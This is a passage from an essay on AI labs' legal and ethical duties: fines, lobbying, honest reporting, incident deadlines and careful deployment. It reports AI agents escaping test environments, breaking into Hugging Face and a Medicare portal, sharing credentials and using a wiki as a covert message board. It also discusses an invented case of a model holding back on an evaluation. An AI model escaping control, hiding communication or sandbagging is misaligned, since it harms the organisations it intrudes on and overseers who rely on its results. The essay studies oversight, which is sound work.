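The comparison overstates how weak the law is, because a company that breaks it also risks lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of staff and customers. A million-dollar fine may be plenty for a late report, but it is very small compared with the gain from a hurried launch. In the earlier example, launching ten days early earned the lab an extra $40 million. If officials had a one-in-four chance of discovering a violation, the fine would have to exceed $160 million to deter the lab on its own.

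Legislators can set larger fines. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, 3% is $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue, compared with 11 minutes for California's fine. The size of California's fine therefore reflects a political choice, and we can infer little from it about what regulation could achieve. Detection is the harder problem, because even a $1.4 billion fine will not deter a lab that is sure nobody will find the three runs.

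### Soft ethics

In a 2018 article on digital governance, the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguished hard ethics, the values that people draw on when they make or change the law, from soft ethics, which concerns what they ought to do beyond existing regulation without going against it. Floridi had the European Union's data-protection rules in mind, and he thought soft ethics made sense only where regulation was already morally sound. Where the law is bad or missing, people need hard ethics to change or create it.

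For a lab, soft ethics might mean testing internal models as carefully as public ones, even if a statute covers only public releases. It might also mean choosing the more cautious of two lawful readings of "material risk". The idea is useful because it stops people from treating compliance as enough. But a company can misuse it by advertising its voluntary ethics to avoid regulation.

Soft ethics doesn't settle the dispute between the three views of what regulation leaves over. Its content depends on current law and shrinks whenever legislators turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, so a defender of full capture can say that good enough regulation would eventually leave it nothing to cover. Floridi's distinction also doesn't show whether the remaining duties belong to a profession or to everyone. Hard ethics is a bigger problem for the full-capture view, because it includes duties that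 people have while they are still deciding what the law should be.

### Duties toward law-making

Labs influence the laws that will bind them. Stone's point about information suggests why this is hard to avoid, since lawmakers need to know what models can do and the labs know most. If Heath is right that companies shouldn't oppose rules that would correct a market failure, a lab also has duties about what it asks of lawmakers. Those duties are difficult to apply, as a dispute over a bill that Anthropic drafted shows.

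Anthropic had supported state regulation before. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "far too blunt an instrument", Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported. Later that year the company backed California's SB 53, though it said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. In June 2026 it published a proposal for federal rules, the Advanced AI Framework.

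In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that would require labs to test frontier models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

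Critics objected most to how hard it would be to stop a dangerous model. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that the government would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work, and that the judge would not defer to the government's assessment. An order would expire after 45 days, and officials would then have to prove the whole case again. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as imminent. The draft also lists halting a model among the powers that states would lose. Wiblin notes that a drafting gap leaves this clause without effect, but thinks Anthropic must have meant it to work.

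The blogger thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collected other reactions. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, accused Anthropic of breaking the condition in its June framework that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime met or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. He considered the draft weaker than those measures. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and he warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer labs the least troublesome audit.

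Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly. His statement appears at length in a second post by thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in the form of a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. He argued that:

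- any override of state law should be narrow, and the draft preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability;
- the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful test before officials can use it;
- the damage thresholds came from California law and would not excuse companies from liability;
- the company had responded to the summer's incidents by letting courts halt a model's internal use and by requiring reports when a model breaks out and reaches outside systems.

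He also accepted that parts of the draft needed work. Anthropic would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model, and it would reconsider the thresholds.

Some of this defence is convincing. Even thezvi called the power over internal use a big improvement. The company also had reason to fear officials with wide discretion, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock and Wiblin both acknowledge that fear, but it doesn't explain why only one federal department should be able to go to court. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same judge, which would add a second way to stop a reckless lab without giving the president more power.

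The defence is weakest on consistency. In June Anthropic had also said that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. It could reasonably have changed its mind or decided that Congress would pass nothing stronger, and Cimino did mention that some members will not support a bill that leaves every state free to regulate. In that case, Anthropic should have told lawmakers plainly that the draft was a compromise. Representative Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. If that version attracts enough votes, the compromise was unnecessary and Anthropic could have asked for more.

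Regulation could capture only part of a lab's duty when it lobbies on AI rules. American lobbyists must already disclose their clients and the issues they work on, and Congress could require companies to publish any bill they circulate. It would be much harder to require a company to propose rules that it sincerely believes are strict enough. A prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed, and the US Constitution protects people's right to petition the government, including for bad laws. More funding and better drafting would not remove these difficulties, though they could close most of the gaps in today's statutes.

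The duty to be honest with lawmakers need not be a professional one, since everyone has it. But the draft would require the government to prove that a danger was imminent, and an evaluator, unlike a lobbyist, can tell lawmakers whether her tests could ever supply that proof.

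## Honest reporting

A lab can give lawmakers a false picture of its models without lying to them. It can quote only its best results, leave an old claim uncorrected, or say nothing until somebody asks. Honest reporting therefore involves at least five duties, each more demanding than the last. For the researcher with the three odd runs, they are:

1. Not lying. She must not write that all sixty runs were normal.
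2. Not misleading by selection. She must not give the score alone if she knows that it will leave readers with a false belief about the model.
3. Correcting errors. If she learns a month later that the model was holding back, she must tell the people who relied on the score.
4. Volunteering what others need to know. She must report the runs even though nobody asked about them.
5. Stating uncertainty. She must say how far the runs weaken the score, and what she still doesn't know.

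### False statements and the good-faith exception

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. It also bars them from misleading people about how they manage that risk or carry out their safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar prohibition in New York's amended RAISE Act.

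The California rule goes further than a ban on lying, because a company can break it without intending to deceive anyone. But it exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception is sensible, since a lab shouldn't be fined whenever better science refutes something it said. But it can also protect a company whose employees keep their doubts to themselves. If the researcher leaves the three runs in the log, the lab can publish the score in good faith. A court would then have to decide whether publishing it was reasonable, given how the lab collects doubts from its staff.

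Officials may also find it hard to learn that a statement is false. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. California's new laws on auditors may partly meet that objection.

The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers that supply "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in response to a formal request from the European Commission. "Incomplete" sets a stricter standard than any wording in the California ban, but the Commission must know what information to request.

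Older, more general laws cover some other statements. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws rather than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. Lecher's (2026) *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. OpenAI may be able to rebut these allegations.

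### Misleading people with true results

Medical research offers good evidence of how much damage selective reporting can do. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with their published versions. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the agency judged positive. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made the result look positive. The remaining 22 were not published. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% were positive, while the agency judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive.

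AI companies can select results in a similar way. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation but released a different version. Its announcement mentioned the experimental version, so Meta didn't lie, but many readers assumed that the ranking described the model they could download. LMArena later ranked the released version 32nd.

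Scientists' norms for honest reporting are stricter than most statutes. Under the US government's policy on misconduct in research it funds, "omitting data or results" counts as falsification if the omission misrepresents the research. The physicist Richard Feynman asked for more in a 1974 speech, telling students to report "everything that you think might make it invalid". By Feynman's standard, the researcher should report the three runs whether or not she thinks they change the conclusion. No statute imposes that standard on scientists in general. They learn it from each other, and a referee or a rival can criticise them for falling short of it. This is roughly how a professional duty should work on the distinct-domain view.

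Regulators have tried to write part of this norm down. Labs that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any runs that materially affect the understanding of a serious risk.

If the researcher's lab picks five of her sixty runs at random, the chance of missing all three odd ones is (55 × 54 × 53) / (60 × 59 × 58), or about 77%, so the AI Office would see at least one of them only about 23% of the time. The lab would have to send 32 runs to raise that to 90%. The requirement to hand over runs that matter works better, but only if somebody at the lab notices that they matter and tells whoever prepares the documents.

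### Late and missing documents

Labs usually describe a model's tests and limits in a document called a model card or system card. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and explained that it was not a frontier model. Google said that its own release was experimental. Both explanations may be true, but people were already using the models with less information about the risks than the companies had.

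None of these releases broke a frontier AI law, because the American laws were not yet in force and the EU's duties for new models did not begin until that August. California now requires a transparency report by the time a company deploys a new frontier model, and New York will require one from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of the minimum contents for New York includes the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, but no test results. Larger developers have to disclose more, which in California includes the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and whether outsiders took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A small company can therefore meet the general requirements while telling readers very little about what its model might do.

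The duty to correct such documents is even weaker. The AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, "up-to-date", and the code requires a new report to the AI Office if a lab's reasons for calling a risk acceptable no longer hold. The new report goes to officials, so customers who read the original claim may never learn of the correction.

### When a company must report an incident

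The duty to volunteer information has the most detailed rules, because legislators have set deadlines for it.

| Rules | Deadline for telling officials | Main events covered |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model |
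| New York (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Close to California's list |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Serious incidents involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk |

When these periods begin matters a great deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul said New York's 72 hours would run from when the company determined that an incident had occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), companies must also report an incident they reasonably believe has occurred. If only a determination counts, a company can gain time by taking longer to reach one. A test of reasonable belief makes that harder, though someone still has to recognise that the facts are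 grounds for the belief.

Many events fall below these thresholds. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can count as an incident without causing injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

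These reports also go to officials, not to the people whose computers a model has entered. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, but a company could meet every deadline in the table and the victim might still not know about the intrusion.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives its own dates for the Hugging Face breach.

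| Date in 2026 | What people inside OpenAI knew | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have | Nothing |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Nothing |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal system | OpenAI told the system's developer about a flaw |
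| 11–13 July | Nobody had noticed that agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing public yet |
| 16–17 July | Staff learned of the breach and asked, as customers, whether it affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 20 July | Staff identified their own agents as likely culprits | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI informed the public |

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, complains that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is true, but given these dates, OpenAI could hardly have disclosed it first. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, faster than any of the general deadlines in California, New York or Europe would have required.

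The earlier dates look worse, because some staff had seen agents getting round their restrictions about eight weeks before the company identified them as the attackers. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An incident-reporting law would have helped little, because there was no breach to report in May and the people who might have prevented one had incomplete information. Staff needed to tell each other about a strange result before anyone knew whether it was serious, and the researcher in the invented case has to decide whether to do the same.

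OpenAI published its account in stages. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's short summary with the victim's much fuller one. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked two outside research groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but leaves out the sighting in May, the decision in June not to stop the test, and OpenAI's response after 19 July. OpenAI disclosed all three itself, but readers mostly have to trust the company and the advisers it hired about who missed the warnings.

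The Medicare case is a clearer failure to volunteer information. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, at least 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it was sent.

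OpenAI said in the email that a model had got in and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Nothing published suggests that this was a lie. The problem was how late OpenAI sent the email and where. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his explanation that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, and had learned that it is better to inform people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

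That last admission is some evidence against the full-capture view. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and a deadline would probably have shortened the month's delay. But a deadline could have helped only because OpenAI had searched its old records and written down what it found. A less thorough company would have had nothing to report. OpenAI has since asked California to require labs to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could compromise other organisations' data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would help, though labs would still have to decide how thoroughly to monitor.

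In a third case, a group of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board earlier in the year. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company kept quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters revealed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident was not clearly either.

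According to Satter, OpenAI said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour and promised to share a framework. The lack of a standard explains some hesitation about what to publish, but it is a poor excuse for keeping quiet about the whole event, since anyone who runs a website would want to know that a company's software had taken over part of it.

### What a chief executive tells the board

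Honest reporting also matters between executives and the directors who oversee them. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

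The phrase does not accuse Altman of lying, since someone can fail to be candid by leaving out what a board needs to know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, described some such omissions in a 2024 interview. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would be more serious if she is right.

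OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed Toner's examples. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Altman's honesty, but it shows that directors can lose confidence in what an executive tells them without being able to point to one decisive falsehood.

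This would be hard to regulate. Company law expects officers to keep their board informed, but a court can't easily say how much a chief executive should mention at each meeting. A rule that he must report every launch is simple to write, but it would not cover the next thing that directors turn out to need and don't know to ask about.

### How sure to sound

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model solved 28 of the sixty problems and that the lab adds stronger safeguards at 30. The researcher could truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold. But if it had continued and solved the three problems on which it stopped early, it would have scored 31. Even ignoring that possibility, if the sixty results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is roughly 34% to 59%, which includes the 50% threshold. The model may also have recognised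 other tests without mentioning it, and the researcher can't quantify that.

An honest report would give all of this in a few sentences. Current law requires only some of it. The EU code requires labs to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they accept a risk, and to explain that margin to the AI Office. California requires large developers to publish the results of their assessments but barely specifies how confident they must be in those results. Legislators could improve on this by requiring an error range for every score, but the range would account only for chance and not for the researcher's main worry, that the test may not be measuring what it should.

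Labs sometimes publish findings that count against them. Anthropic wrote that its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI reported in its own paper on GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor, as Koch points out while criticising the company. Neither company would have had much to fear from a regulator if it had used vaguer words.

### Good and bad reasons to wait

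Security is often a good reason to withhold details, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. OpenAI followed normal practice on 6 July when it reported the flaw in its internal system only to the developer. California lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity if they justify the redactions.

Privacy can also be a good reason to withhold information. The Office of Rep. Casar published a letter complaining that OpenAI had failed to release logs members of Congress requested. Those logs presumably contain passwords and access tokens the agents found, since OpenAI says the agents shared such credentials with each other. The company could remove them before releasing the logs, so privacy is a better reason to redact the logs than to withhold them.

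Of the reasons for delaying a warning, an unfinished investigation is the hardest to judge. Early accounts are often wrong, and a company that warns everyone about everything will waste people's time. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations. But an organisation usually loses little from a false alarm. If checking a warning takes an agency 10 hours and an undetected breach would create 1,000 hours of work, the agency would want to hear about any suspicion with more than a 1 in 100 chance of being correct.

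So these reasons usually justify delaying the details, but seldom justify hiding the event from the people it affects. A company can say what it knows, mark what it doesn't, and add corrections later. OpenAI revised its account of the Hugging Face breach several times, for example to add that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a sign of failure if the company dates them, because readers can then see what it knew and when.

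### How pilots report mistakes

Aviation once faced a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

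The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes what others can learn from. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where there was an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA discovers it some other way. Airlines must still notify investigators of accidents at once.

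A scheme like this would suit the on-call staff of 27 June, or an evaluator who isn't sure that three odd runs mean anything. Other labs could learn of a warning sign before it led to a disaster, a chance TWA's pilots didn't have. American law so far offers AI staff less. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California protects employees who tell officials about an incident their company failed to report. That protection is meant for employees in a dispute with their employer, whereas most of NASA's reports come from people admitting an ordinary mistake.

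Two features of aviation reporting would be hard to copy in AI. There are thousands of flights every day, so a report without names is reasonably anonymous. With only a handful of AI labs, anyone in the field could guess which one had trained the model. Protection is also easier to justify for a pilot who misread a chart than for a company that decided to say nothing for a month. An AI scheme would need to protect an engineer who reports her own error while still letting officials penalise executives who withhold her report.

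## Careful deployment

If the researcher does report her three odd runs, the executives could order more tests, launch with stronger safeguards, or postpone the launch. A lab deploys a model carefully if it finds out what harm the model could do, matches its safeguards to that harm, and holds the model back when it can't do both.

The duty begins before a model goes on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no customer was using them. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states complained that the company had not confirmed that its isolated test environment was actually isolated.

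### What waiting costs and what it prevents

Under the law of negligence, people who carelessly injure others must compensate them. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, and the claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). Strict liability can require a company to pay for the harm its product does even if the company was careful.

A standard of reasonable care leaves open how much care is enough. Learned Hand, the judge who had found the tugboat owners liable for lacking radios, gave a well-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner owed a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

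*B* < *P* × *L*

In an invented example, a two-month delay would cost a lab $200 million but remove a 0.5% chance that its model causes $100 billion of damage. The expected loss from launching now is $500 million, so the lab ought to wait.

But the lab can pay victims only what it has. If it can raise $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their shares and the victims bear the other $80 billion.

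| Invented figures | Everyone affected | The lab alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss at 0.5% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Launch |

A court that applied Hand's formula would find the lab negligent, but the lab would still have no financial reason to wait. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. In the example, liability deters the lab only if it can pay more than $40 billion. Anthropic, which was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, could probably raise that much, but a company of its size has the same problem with rarer and larger disasters. A 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $1 billion, but a lab worth $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $100 million of it.

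Legislators could require labs to buy insurance, so that they pay for the risk in advance. Insurers would then have to estimate the probability of a loss, and nobody knows how to do that well. The lab should wait if the probability is 0.5%, but under the formula it may launch if the probability is 0.1%, because the expected loss is then only $100 million. The three odd runs may be the best evidence the lab has about which figure is closer. If the researcher leaves them in the log and doesn't tell the executives, the executives could apply the formula correctly but use the wrong probability.

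They also need to know how much the delay would reduce the risk. If two more months of testing would remove only a third of it, waiting would prevent about $167 million of expected harm but cost $200 million.

Many people would object that Hand's formula weighs the lab's lost revenue against strangers' lives. The people at risk from the launch never agreed to it, and most of them gain little from it. They may reasonably think the lab owes them more caution than the formula requires, and that the legal standard is only a minimum.

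### Laws that hold a lab to its own plan

The newer laws on frontier AI apply before anyone is hurt. A lab that signs the EU's Code of Practice undertakes to go through these steps with its most capable models:

1. Identify the serious risks, including at least four that the code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
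2. Analyse each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm is.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria the lab set in advance.
4. If it isn't, add safeguards and analyse the risk again.
5. If it still isn't acceptable, restrict the model, withdraw it or don't release it.

This covers everything in the definition of care above. A lab writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk, though the AI Office can question them.

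California's SB 53 gives large developers even more freedom. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. As Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), the Midas Project argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without them.

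OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the extra safeguards were required only for models that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had explained this reading in its safety report for the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, who later criticised Anthropic's draft bill, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

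The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. That left the legal question open. It is hard to answer because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged the evidence. Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever drafted it. If judges read safety frameworks the same way, labs will have a reason to write them clearly, but otherwise a vague framework will be safer for a lab than a precise one.

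Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, it may not have taken enough care, because it launched without being sure whether the model had the ability that would have made the safeguards necessary. Under Hand's formula, a lab has a duty to adopt a low-burden safeguard even against an unlikely danger. OpenAI's best defence would be that the safeguards were burdensome or would have done little good, but its reading of the framework has no bearing on either claim.

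### A pledge to pause

A lab can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it first. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed, in the original version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic said that it had learned the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent. The new version provides for published risk reports and external review, and includes recommendations for the whole industry.

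There is a reasonable case for the change. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, the public might be no safer. A lab that keeps working and publishes what it learns about the risks could do more good, especially if lawmakers use the reports to write rules for everyone. A pledge that the company expected to break under pressure would also have misled people.

On the other hand, the pledge mattered only when keeping it would be expensive, most obviously when competitors were strong. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens' song to make him want to steer toward them. A company that expects commercial pressure has the same reason to bind itself in advance.

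It is also unclear who could release Anthropic from the pledge. Some employees may have joined the company, and some customers may have chosen it, partly because of the pledge, though they knew the company could revise its policy.

SB 53 allows such changes, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage labs to weaken their frameworks, since a company can now be penalized for breaking a promise that was once voluntary. Nothing published shows that this influenced Anthropic, which had supported the law, but a pledge to pause is the sort of promise that a cautious company lawyer would want to remove. A standard shared by evaluators at every lab would be harder to weaken, because no single company could repeal it.

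### Holding back when rivals don't

Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is the replaceability defence applied to a whole company. Whether it works depends partly on what rivals would do. Suppose that waiting two months cuts the chance of the $100 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%, but some customers move to a careless rival, raising its chance of causing a similar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Waiting still reduces the total risk by 0.3 points, or $300 million of expected harm, which is more than the $200 million it costs. Waiting would fail Hand's test only if the rival's added risk exceeded 0.2 points. An executive who says that rivals make waiting pointless should therefore be able to estimate how much risk those rivals would add.

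The defence is more convincing for research than for a single launch. A lab that stopped training new models for a year might fall behind the frontier, and its rivals could carry on. Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what happens next (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking every lab to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

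On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one lab from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, which the two engineers asked to approve an unsafe design also face.

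The letter showed employees that many people at rival labs shared their worry, which is the kind of thing the two engineers needed to know about each other. But signing it required little sacrifice. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and did not promise to slow down or refuse any work. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so an employee who signed was not defying her employer. Her signature is good evidence that she shares the worry, but it doesn't tell us much about what she would give up to act on it.

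On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. The statement came from the main sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws, the strictest American rules on frontier AI, and it asked companies to do something those laws did not require. The sponsors expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, and wrote that the labs had the "moral responsibility" to take extraordinary action. Their appeal suggests that labs have duties of care while the law catches up. It doesn't refute the full-capture view, because the sponsors still wanted stronger laws and a faster legislature might not have needed to ask.

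OpenAI had by then shown that one company can stop some of its work without an agreement. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In late September it scrapped the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. These decisions are evidence that a lab can hold back alone, at least for a while, but weaker evidence that it could wait for a year.

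They also don't show whether OpenAI held back out of duty or to protect itself. State attorneys general were demanding explanations, and another escape could have brought more lawsuits and stricter laws. The clearest sign of duty would be a lab giving up a profitable launch because of a danger no outsider knew about, but outsiders would probably never hear about that decision.

### Agreeing to slow down

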